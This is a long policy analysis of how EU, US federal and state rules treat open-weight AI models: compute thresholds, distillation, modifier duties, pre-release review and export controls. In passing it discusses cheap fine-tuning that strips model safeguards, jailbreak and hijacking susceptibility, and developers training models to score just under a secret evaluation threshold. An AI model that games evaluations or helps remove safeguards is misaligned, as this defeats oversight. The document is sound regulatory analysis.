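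It is harder for outsiders to tell whether Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025, qualifies for the exemption. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that it has 41 billion active weights out of 675 billion, has an Apache 2.0 licence and was trained on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. It would cross the threshold with about 41 trillion tokens or, on the Commission's assumptions about speed, after about 78 days of training. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information on the data used for the main stage of training.

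Kimi K3's total of 2.8 trillion weights also doesn't show whether it crosses the threshold. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4, K3 would cross the threshold with 52 billion active weights, less than 2% of its total. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its weights at a time, so K3 may well be above the threshold, but this is a guess based on another company's design.

### What the count includes and leaves out

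Cumulative compute covers everything that directly adjusts the weights, including fine-tuning. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, it must also count the compute that produced those weights. The developer does not have to count safety evaluations, failed experiments or the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The most important omission is the compute used to train the "teacher" in distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Under paragraph 122 of the guidelines, the student's total excludes this compute but includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, even those the developer discarded, unless the answers are publicly accessible.

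Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations training a closed teacher model with 400 billion active weights, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training text for a student model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, so this adds 8 × 10^23 operations to the student's total. If the student has 50 billion active weights and is trained on 10 trillion tokens in all, its training takes another 3 × 10^24 operations. The student's total is 3.8 × 10^24, or 38% of the threshold, although the teacher's training used five times the threshold.

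There are good reasons to leave out the teacher's training compute. If it all counted toward the student's total, even a student small enough to run on a phone would be presumed to have systemic risk. A developer that uses another company's model as a teacher may also not know how much compute went into it. AI-generated text is common on the web too, as DeepSeek found in V3's training data, and nobody could trace the compute behind all of it.

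But the omission weakens the link between compute and ability, which is the reason for having a threshold. A student model with high-impact capabilities should still count as having systemic risk under the Act's basic definition, however little compute it used. In practice, the Commission would have to notice the model, because for now the guidelines tie the duty to notify to compute. As with any designation, it might do so only after the weights were public.

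### Who is responsible for an altered model

Under the one-third rule for modifiers, someone who alters DeepSeek-V3 would ordinarily become a provider only after training it on about 4.9 trillion more tokens, a third of the original number. Very few people who adapt open models train them that much, and the European Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Changing a model's behaviour takes far less compute. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens trying to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on that many tokens would take about 6.7 × 10^19 operations, or 0.002% of its original training compute. A person who did this to remove V3's safeguards and then published the result would have no provider duties under the rule.

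The rule measures the compute used for a modification relative to that used for the original model, so that it treats large and small models alike. Training on the same amount of new text takes more compute on a large model, so a fixed limit would catch modest changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. A relative limit makes sense for paperwork, since a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes shouldn't have to document the whole model. It makes less sense for safety, because removing safeguards takes little compute and can affect safety far more than months of harmless training.

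The Commission's reasoning leaves the original provider responsible for small modifications. The Commission says that a provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third limit would change a model's systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, the developer must therefore plan for fine-tuning attacks that need little compute, but nobody has to do this for a model below the threshold.

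The exemption doesn't require developers to publish their compute, and keeping it secret can also create legal duties for people who build on their models. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Someone modifying Mistral Large 3 might reach the lower limit with about 135 billion tokens, even though a third of the true compute would probably be much higher.

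The rules may also leave a gap near the threshold. If another company trained V4-Pro further, using 10% of the original compute, the total would exceed 10^25, but the compute the company added would be well below the one-third limit. It isn't clear that anyone would have to notify the Commission. The limit is only indicative, so the AI Office could still treat the company as a provider if the model had changed significantly.

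### Safety duties once the weights are public

The Act's safety duties last for a model's whole life, which is awkward for a provider that has released the model openly. The most detailed guidance is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* confirms that following it is an adequate way to comply. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in another way and may get more requests for information.

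| Duty | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model's dangerous abilities | Reassess it if new tools or methods make it more capable |
| Reducing risk | Filter data, train refusals, delay or stage the release | Publish a safer version, which nobody has to use |
| Monitoring | Study similar models and past incidents | Watch forums, code repositories and known malware |
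| Incident reporting | Set up ways for people to report harm | Report within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement |
| Security | Protect the weights from theft | Nothing for weights that are already public |

Providers therefore have to do most of the useful work before release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires safeguards to suit the way a provider distributes its model and to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning. A filter that runs only on the provider's servers can't meet this standard for a downloadable model. Providers must also leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model's abilities and for people who disable its safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is a good example of the testing this calls for.

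If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. The Code's other options include tightening the licence and withdrawing or recalling the model, but these do little once people have copies. The Code also suggests withholding the weights at first and giving a small group access.

A provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and other serious harm within 15. These deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If the model was downloaded, the provider may never find out unless the police or a journalist discovers the connection.

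*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues that rules like these were designed for closed models and that many safeguards become irrelevant once the weights are public. Users can avoid request limits, disable watermarks on AI-written text and run the model without monitoring. The paper discusses an earlier draft of the Code, but its point about monitoring still holds for the final version. Its argument is less convincing as a criticism of the duties as a whole, because a provider can test a model and decide not to publish it.

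The security duty ends when a provider publishes its weights, since there is no point in guarding a file that anyone can download. The Code also lifts this duty from any model, open or closed, that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. Each strong open release can therefore relax the security rules for weaker closed models. This is reasonable in principle because a thief could download a better model instead. The rule is harder to apply when the closed model is worse than the open one at hacking but better at biology.

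The Code gives independent researchers access and protections that the exemption doesn't. Providers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they ordinarily can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and other researchers proposed. But the Code covers only evaluators the provider accepts, and providers can skip the access requirement for models no riskier than one already judged safe.

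### Notifications so far and plans to change the threshold

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. No open-weight provider seems to have said publicly that it has notified the Commission or contested a classification, and the Commission has not officially announced any designation. The AI Office must have its own working list, since Mätzler reports that it sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk in August.

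A public list would be useful even if it contained only names. Companies that build on an open model could see whether its provider owes them documentation, and people who modify such a model would know which compute limit applies to them.

The threshold may change. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 had led EU policymakers to consider updating the threshold. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission can make the change through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law.

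In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The European Commission describes the threshold as "currently under review".

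If the threshold were raised to 10^26, every model in the table would fall below it. Providers of open models with suitable licences would keep the exemption and would have no safety duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, unless the Commission classified their models on other grounds. This would be reasonable for Llama 3.1 405B, which is no longer close to the most advanced models. It would be riskier for the strongest models of 2026, some of which can attack simulated company networks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch efficient models would also catch many models that pose little danger.

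Compute still has a great advantage as a threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. Test results come later, but they measure what the model can do. The Commission could keep 10^25 as the point at which developers must give notice, then use capability tests to decide, before the weights are public, which models need the full set of duties. Article 51 already lets it add benchmarks to the threshold. But according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 made the review of the compute threshold a priority and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, which suggests that adding capability tests is not the Commission's first concern.

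## The White House exemption for American open-weight models

In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a framework for testing the most capable American models before release. The framework leaves out models whose weights the public can download, according to several news reports. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an open model loses its exemption when it becomes capable enough to pose systemic risk.

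The White House has not published the framework. Almost everything outsiders know about the exemption comes from journalists' conversations with mostly unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. The executive order behind the framework is public, but it doesn't distinguish between open and closed models.

### The June executive order

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in May, with technology executives present. According to Fortune (2026), he disliked the text and cancelled the event because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed the final version on 2 June without a ceremony.

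The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

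- ask the government whether a model they are working on is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help to choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. Officials therefore can't use the section to stop a company from publishing weights, whether or not the framework exempts open models.

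The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

### What the press reported

On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.

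Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, writes that it covers open models made by American companies, while the other reports describe an exemption for open models in general. The difference may not matter much because, according to Ramkumar, the White House asks only American companies to submit models under the framework, so a Chinese open model would be outside it even without an exemption.

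| Developer | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| American | Expected to submit it, if it is state of the art and a national security risk | Exempt |
| Chinese | Apparently outside the framework | Outside the framework |

Companies can't easily check whether their models are covered, because the threshold is also classified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they were allowed to submit a model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

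More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials defend the secrecy on national security grounds and because the document is still changing. That is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just under the threshold, but a poor one to hide which kinds of model the framework covers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made a similar distinction to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

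### Whether the exemption has lasted

The exemption looked temporary from the start. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. A week later, a White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This account comes from 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's report.

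In November AISI found that an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 by one measure, its performance on three simulated networks. But its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. The official's condition would matter only when an American open-weight model reached the same level.

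The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, doesn't appear to have ended the exemption. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent oversight by company boards. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

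The accord applies to companies, while the August framework applies to particular models. Most of the six signatories, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, have published open-weight models. An outside evaluator checking how Meta decides to release its models could look at Muse Spark Open as well as its closed models, and Basu mentions no exception for open weights. Companies that didn't sign have made no such commitment.

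The exemption has probably survived, though some companies that benefit from it now have other commitments. This is uncertain because officials could change the unpublished framework without telling the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and the White House doesn't appear to have announced any change to the exemption since.

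### What an exemption from a voluntary review is worth

The exemption matters even though the review is voluntary. Executives told Ramkumar's newspaper, *The Wall Street Journal*, that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

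An exempt developer avoids this pressure, a delay of up to 30 days, and the conditions of the review. According to *Scoop*, a model under review would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the company's own employees would have limited access. That restriction could slow work at a company whose engineers rely on its newest model to write code.

The exemption could also hurt the companies it is meant to help. Some people in the industry told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Administration officials share this worry, according to 凤凰网科技. A bank, for example, may well choose a closed model that the government has tested over a cheaper open one that it hasn't.

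The government could avoid this by letting open developers submit models voluntarily. A small company confident in its model could then get the same recognition as OpenAI. But if submission became normal, a company that declined would have to explain why, and the exemption would lose much of its value.

The exemption would matter more if testing became compulsory. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for mandatory government testing before release for models "at the true frontier". If lawmakers required this testing and kept the exemption, publishing a model's weights would release a company from a legal duty.

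### Weights and nationality

The framework's reported exemption depends on whether the public can download a model's weights. The framework as a whole depends on whether the developer is American. As far as anyone has reported, the licence, training data and documentation make no difference.

The White House exemption covers different models from the EU one. Meta can't use the EU exemption for Muse Spark Open because the model's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, but the model is exempt in the United States. Ai2's Olmo 3, which is released with all its data and code, gets the same US treatment as Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek's V4-Flash should qualify for the EU exemption, but it falls outside the US framework mainly because DeepSeek is Chinese.

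Ignoring the licence is sensible in a policy about hacking, because attackers ignore licences too. It also spares officials the dispute over what "open source" means, but they still have to decide what counts as open-weight. If a company gives its weights to 50 approved customers, it isn't clear whether its model counts as open-weight. If it does count, a developer could avoid the review while keeping the model from almost everyone. Limiting the exemption to weights that anyone can download would prevent this.

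The order of release could matter too. Meta offered the closed Muse Spark before it published the weights of a later version. If a company hosts a state-of-the-art model first, the government might review it as a closed model, with filters that run on the company's servers. People who later download the weights won't get those filters, so a good result in the first review wouldn't show that the open-weight release was safe.

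A developer's nationality affects what the government can do about criminal misuse of a model, because American officials can ask an American company for early access and expect an answer. Nationality is therefore a reasonable limit on a voluntary scheme, but it is close to useless as a guide to misuse risk because it doesn't affect what a model can do for a criminal.

### The case for the exemption

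Competition with China is the main argument for the exemption. American companies, including Nvidia, are trying to offer an alternative to cheap Chinese models, and a review could slow them down while DeepSeek and Moonshot remained free to release theirs. The administration had already called for support for open-source and open-weight AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, partly so that American models would become the standard abroad.

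Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want more open models, since people need chips to run them. Its staff took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that Nvidia may have secured the exemption, but doesn't prove it.

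The delay is at most thirty days, and a laboratory that spends months training a model can usually plan for it. The response to a bad result matters more. If officials persuaded an American company to hold back its weights and a Chinese company published an equally capable model two months later, the review would have achieved little except to leave the market to the Chinese model. This reasoning applies the idea of marginal risk to a whole country's developers.

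Wide access is another argument for the exemption. Small companies, universities and public bodies benefit from open weights, and a 30-day wait would only delay those benefits. But they would lose the benefits of a model if the review deterred its developer from publishing it. Small developers without lawyers or government contacts are the most likely to be deterred.

If the government has a limited number of evaluators and can ask companies for help only so often, it also makes some practical sense to focus those requests on closed models. The government needs a company's help to test a closed model properly, but it can download an open one. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way after their developers had published them.

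Dahlkamp and colleagues also note that open-weight models don't yet match the best American closed ones. By the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of ability, officials may already have reviewed a closed model at that level and know roughly what to expect.

But this last argument mostly applies to models that don't need an exemption. The framework covers only state-of-the-art models, so an open model that trails the frontier would be outside it anyway. The exemption makes a difference when an open model has caught up, and then the argument no longer applies. The best reply is that nobody has defined "state of the art", so a blanket exemption spares open developers from guessing whether their models are covered.

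### The case against it

The exemption removes pre-release review for American open-weight models. Such review matters more for these models than for closed ones, because a developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded. If a closed model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital software, its developer can still block those requests after launch.

The same applies to the trusted partners. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Partners with early access could use a model to find and repair flaws before criminals had it. This head start matters more when the model is about to be available to everyone without monitoring. But if only closed models can be "covered", the programme wouldn't give these defenders a powerful open model.

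Nolan points out that the exemption also leaves unreviewed the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. This objection is weaker, because ending the exemption would add a review only for American models and wouldn't make Chinese companies submit theirs.

Another problem is that the order's benchmark focuses on cybersecurity and leaves out biology. The case for testing before release is stronger in biology, because open weights help defenders less there than in cybersecurity. Removing the exemption would not fix this unless the benchmark were also widened to cover biology.

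The case against the exemption seems stronger for frontier models. The review is short, officials can't use it to forbid a release, and it would give the developer information while the developer could still act on it. The exemption does no harm for weaker models, but the state-of-the-art condition would already exclude them from review. Bringing open models into the framework once they reached a set level of capability, a change the official described to WIRED, would therefore be an improvement. It would still not cover Chinese models, which the government could test only after release.

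### Export controls and published weights

Export controls, which require licences to send sensitive goods and technology abroad, give the government more power than a voluntary review does. They also treat published weights differently from closed ones.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. Along with limits on chips, it would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It didn't apply to published weights. It also left out closed models that were less capable than the strongest open-weight one, much as the EU's Code of Practice relaxes its security rules for such models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

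Published weights are excluded because American export regulations mostly don't cover information and software that has been made public with no restrictions on passing it on. A licence works by controlling who receives something, which it can't do once anyone can download the file. Free-speech law is another reason for caution, since American courts have treated some encryption source code as protected speech. It is unsettled whether they would treat weights the same way, because weights, unlike source code, aren't written by a person.

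The principle has exceptions. The regulations still cover files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, and some published encryption software. The Commerce Department could try to add weights to these exceptions, but this would do little about copies that people abroad already had.

The licence and the conditions of access may matter here. If approved users have to promise not to share the weights, the developer probably hasn't published them in the sense the regulations require, and the weights could remain subject to control. A model like Olmo 3, which anyone can download and pass on, is much more clearly outside those controls.

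The Commerce Department can still act against individual closed models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The ban was over by early August.

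Such an order could not have switched off Kimi K3. That is a serious disadvantage if a model turns out to be dangerous, but it protects independent research. A university halfway through a study of Mythos 5 in June would have lost access overnight, but it could have carried on if it had been studying downloaded weights.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because developers need them for training and many users need them to run the largest models. But chip controls apply equally to companies that intend to publish their weights and companies that don't. The August framework could have distinguished between the two among American companies before release, but it exempts those that intend to publish.

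## State laws and congressional bills that cover open models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and none appears to exempt open-source developers. Whether the laws apply depends on how much compute a developer used and how much revenue it has. Three bills in Congress would go further and let the federal government block dangerous models. Under most of these rules, a developer who publishes weights has the same duties as one who keeps them private, though some duties are harder to perform once other people have copies.

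### The three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, which it defines as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

All these developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The report gives details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The reporting requirement is less stringent for developers with revenue under $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

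Larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to deploy a model. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

The other two states largely followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. A draft of Illinois's SB 315 describes the safety framework in much the same words as California's law does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice, because the developers operate in these states as well as everywhere else.

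| Law | Training compute | Revenue for the heavier duties | Starts | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | January 2026 | Short report from smaller developers too |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Outside audits, registration and fees |

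*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. This approach suits open developers because they can write their report and framework before releasing the weights, and neither document requires them to control what people do with their copies.

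### Which open models are covered

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models of any kind exceed 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

The best-known open-weight models are well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. By the estimates in the section on the EU threshold, Llama 3.1 405B used 38% of that compute and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 9%. Kimi K3 is probably below the threshold too. If Moonshot trained K3 on 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4, K3 would need about 520 billion active weights to reach it. That would be 19% of its weights, whereas V4-Pro uses about 3%.

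This is a serious weakness, since K3 got through one of AISI's simulated company networks and its successor did better. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a similar point about DeepSeek's models of the time. California's threshold didn't capture them, although CAISI had found them much easier to jailbreak or hijack than comparable American models. (Hijacking means tricking an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions.)

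SB 53 has a way to correct this. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the definitions need updating and consider the views of the open-source community, among others. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

The laws also apply to each model separately. OpenAI is large enough to face the heavier duties for its strongest models, but a developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. By the usual estimate, gpt-oss was trained with less than 4% of the compute that would make it a frontier model, so OpenAI could release a similar model today without writing anything about it to comply with the three states' laws.

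Distillation widens this gap, since a small student model can learn from a teacher model above the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. SB 53 has no such rule.

The revenue threshold makes more sense as a measure of which developers can afford to comply than as a measure of misuse risk. If Ai2 trained an Olmo model with more than 10^26 operations, California would probably require only the shorter report.

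### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

SB 53's definition of deployment clearly covers open weights, though it doesn't mention them. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal reference site, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Downloadable weights allow all of these, so a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it posts the weights.

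Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore send the weights to outside testers, fix the problems they find, and then write the report. This helps safety research, but only by researchers the developer chooses.

Under SB 53, the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report include unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, that results in death or injury. Apache 2.0 gives everyone permission to modify the weights, so a death caused by an altered copy wouldn't fit this description. If the licence forbids harmful uses, someone could argue that the modification was unauthorised. This is one of the few places where the licence might change a developer's duties under SB 53, and the law's drafters probably didn't intend it.

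The developer would still have to report an incident in which a catastrophic risk came about, but SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A smaller incident involving an open model could go unreported, even if the developer would have to report the same incident with stolen weights.

SB 53 also limits when developers can argue that dangerous information is already available. The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes risks from information available in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore disregard information in a textbook, but not the output of DeepSeek's latest model, even though anyone can download it. This stops small marginal risks from adding up unnoticed over a series of releases. The law lets companies set their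 own limits, so a company can still compare its model with others when deciding whether to publish it.

People who fine-tune a published model have almost no duties. California's SB 53 counts someone as a frontier developer only if they themselves use enough compute to pass the threshold. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and posts the result would therefore have no duties under this law, as under the EU's one-third rule.

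Publishing weights makes the laws harder for a developer to avoid. Crowell & Moring says the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. A company with a closed model could block customers in Illinois, but a company that has posted its weights can only forbid their use there and rely on people to comply.

Illinois could have trouble enforcing its own rule for the same reason. From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The statement covers simple details such as ownership and contacts. But if an open developer lets it lapse, the state can penalise the company but can't remove the model.

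### The dispute over altered models in SB 1047

A much stricter California bill from 2024, *SB 1047*, would have banned developers from making a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The ban would also have applied to "covered model derivatives", which included most fine-tuned versions. Someone who altered a model would have taken over responsibility for it only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the changes.

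This made an open-weight developer responsible for what strangers might do to its model. Critics said that no company could accept that and still publish weights. Supporters could reply that developers should expect cheap attacks on safeguards, and the later experiments on gpt-oss show that a developer can test for them in advance. Both points are fair. A law can reasonably require a developer to test for foreseeable modifications, but requiring it to guarantee that no modification will ever be harmful is much less reasonable.

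The bill also required developers to be able to shut down their models, according to a later California Assembly analysis. Legislators limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control after open-source developers pointed out that they couldn't shut down anyone else's. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them. SB 53 dropped the ban, the shutdown requirement and the rules on derivatives, but kept compute as its main test.

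### How open-source developers changed a California bill

Legislators often implicitly assume that one company controls a product from start to finish. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes what happened when California made this assumption about operating systems.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 (AB 1043) requires operating system providers to ask users for their age or birth date when they set up an account. The system must then give apps the user's age range. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily because they run the accounts. Many versions of Linux, the free operating system, have no central accounts, and some are the work of a few volunteers. The law also seemed to hold people responsible for merely writing code that someone else put into an operating system or app.

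Open-source organisations, developers and users objected, and legislators responded with AB 1856. The revised wording clarifies that the duties apply to complete consumer products, not their components. It also excludes from the term "operating system provider" anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

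Slater argues for matching duties to what each person knows and controls, not for exempting open source from regulation. That approach seems right, but the revised bill uses the licence as a substitute for control, and a licence doesn't always show who has control. For example, a company could sell laptops with an open-source operating system and run the user accounts itself. It could ask users their ages, yet the licence might exempt it.

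The same open-licence test would work badly for frontier models, because DeepSeek's models would pass it however good they were at hacking. In the age law, an open licence at least suggests that a project has no accounts.

AI laws have also assumed that developers keep control of their models after release. The 2024 version of California's AI Transparency Act required large developers of image, video and audio generators to mark their output as AI-made. If a developer learned that a licensee had removed the marking feature, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. A developer can't do that under Apache 2.0, which makes the copyright permission irrevocable. Slater notes that this permanence is part of what makes open-source software safe to build on. A better rule would require developers to include the marking feature at release and hold anyone who removes it responsible.

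### The three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the federal bills. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a broad draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. They introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the June draft with the state laws.

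The July version resembled the state laws. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which officials could change by rule. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and the largest of them would also hire licensed outside organisations to check their work. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill was also meant to replace differing state rules with a national standard.

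Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. In the first days of December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three current texts.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three congressional bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

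| Bill | Who checks the model | Could a developer publish a covered model's weights without approval? | Reported relief for open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Apparently yes, unless the government blocked it | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No | None |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Only after testing, and the Commerce Secretary could block it | None |

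The answers in the third column assume that publishing weights counts as releasing a model, as it does in California. Hashim and colleagues mention no special treatment for open models in any of the bills, but they say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which reportedly exempts open-weight models from testing. If Congress copied that exemption into a licensing law, a company could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

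The SAFE AI Act fits open models best in one respect, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, so officials could find a problem well before anyone posted the weights. Before testing a model meant for open release, though, evaluators would need to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

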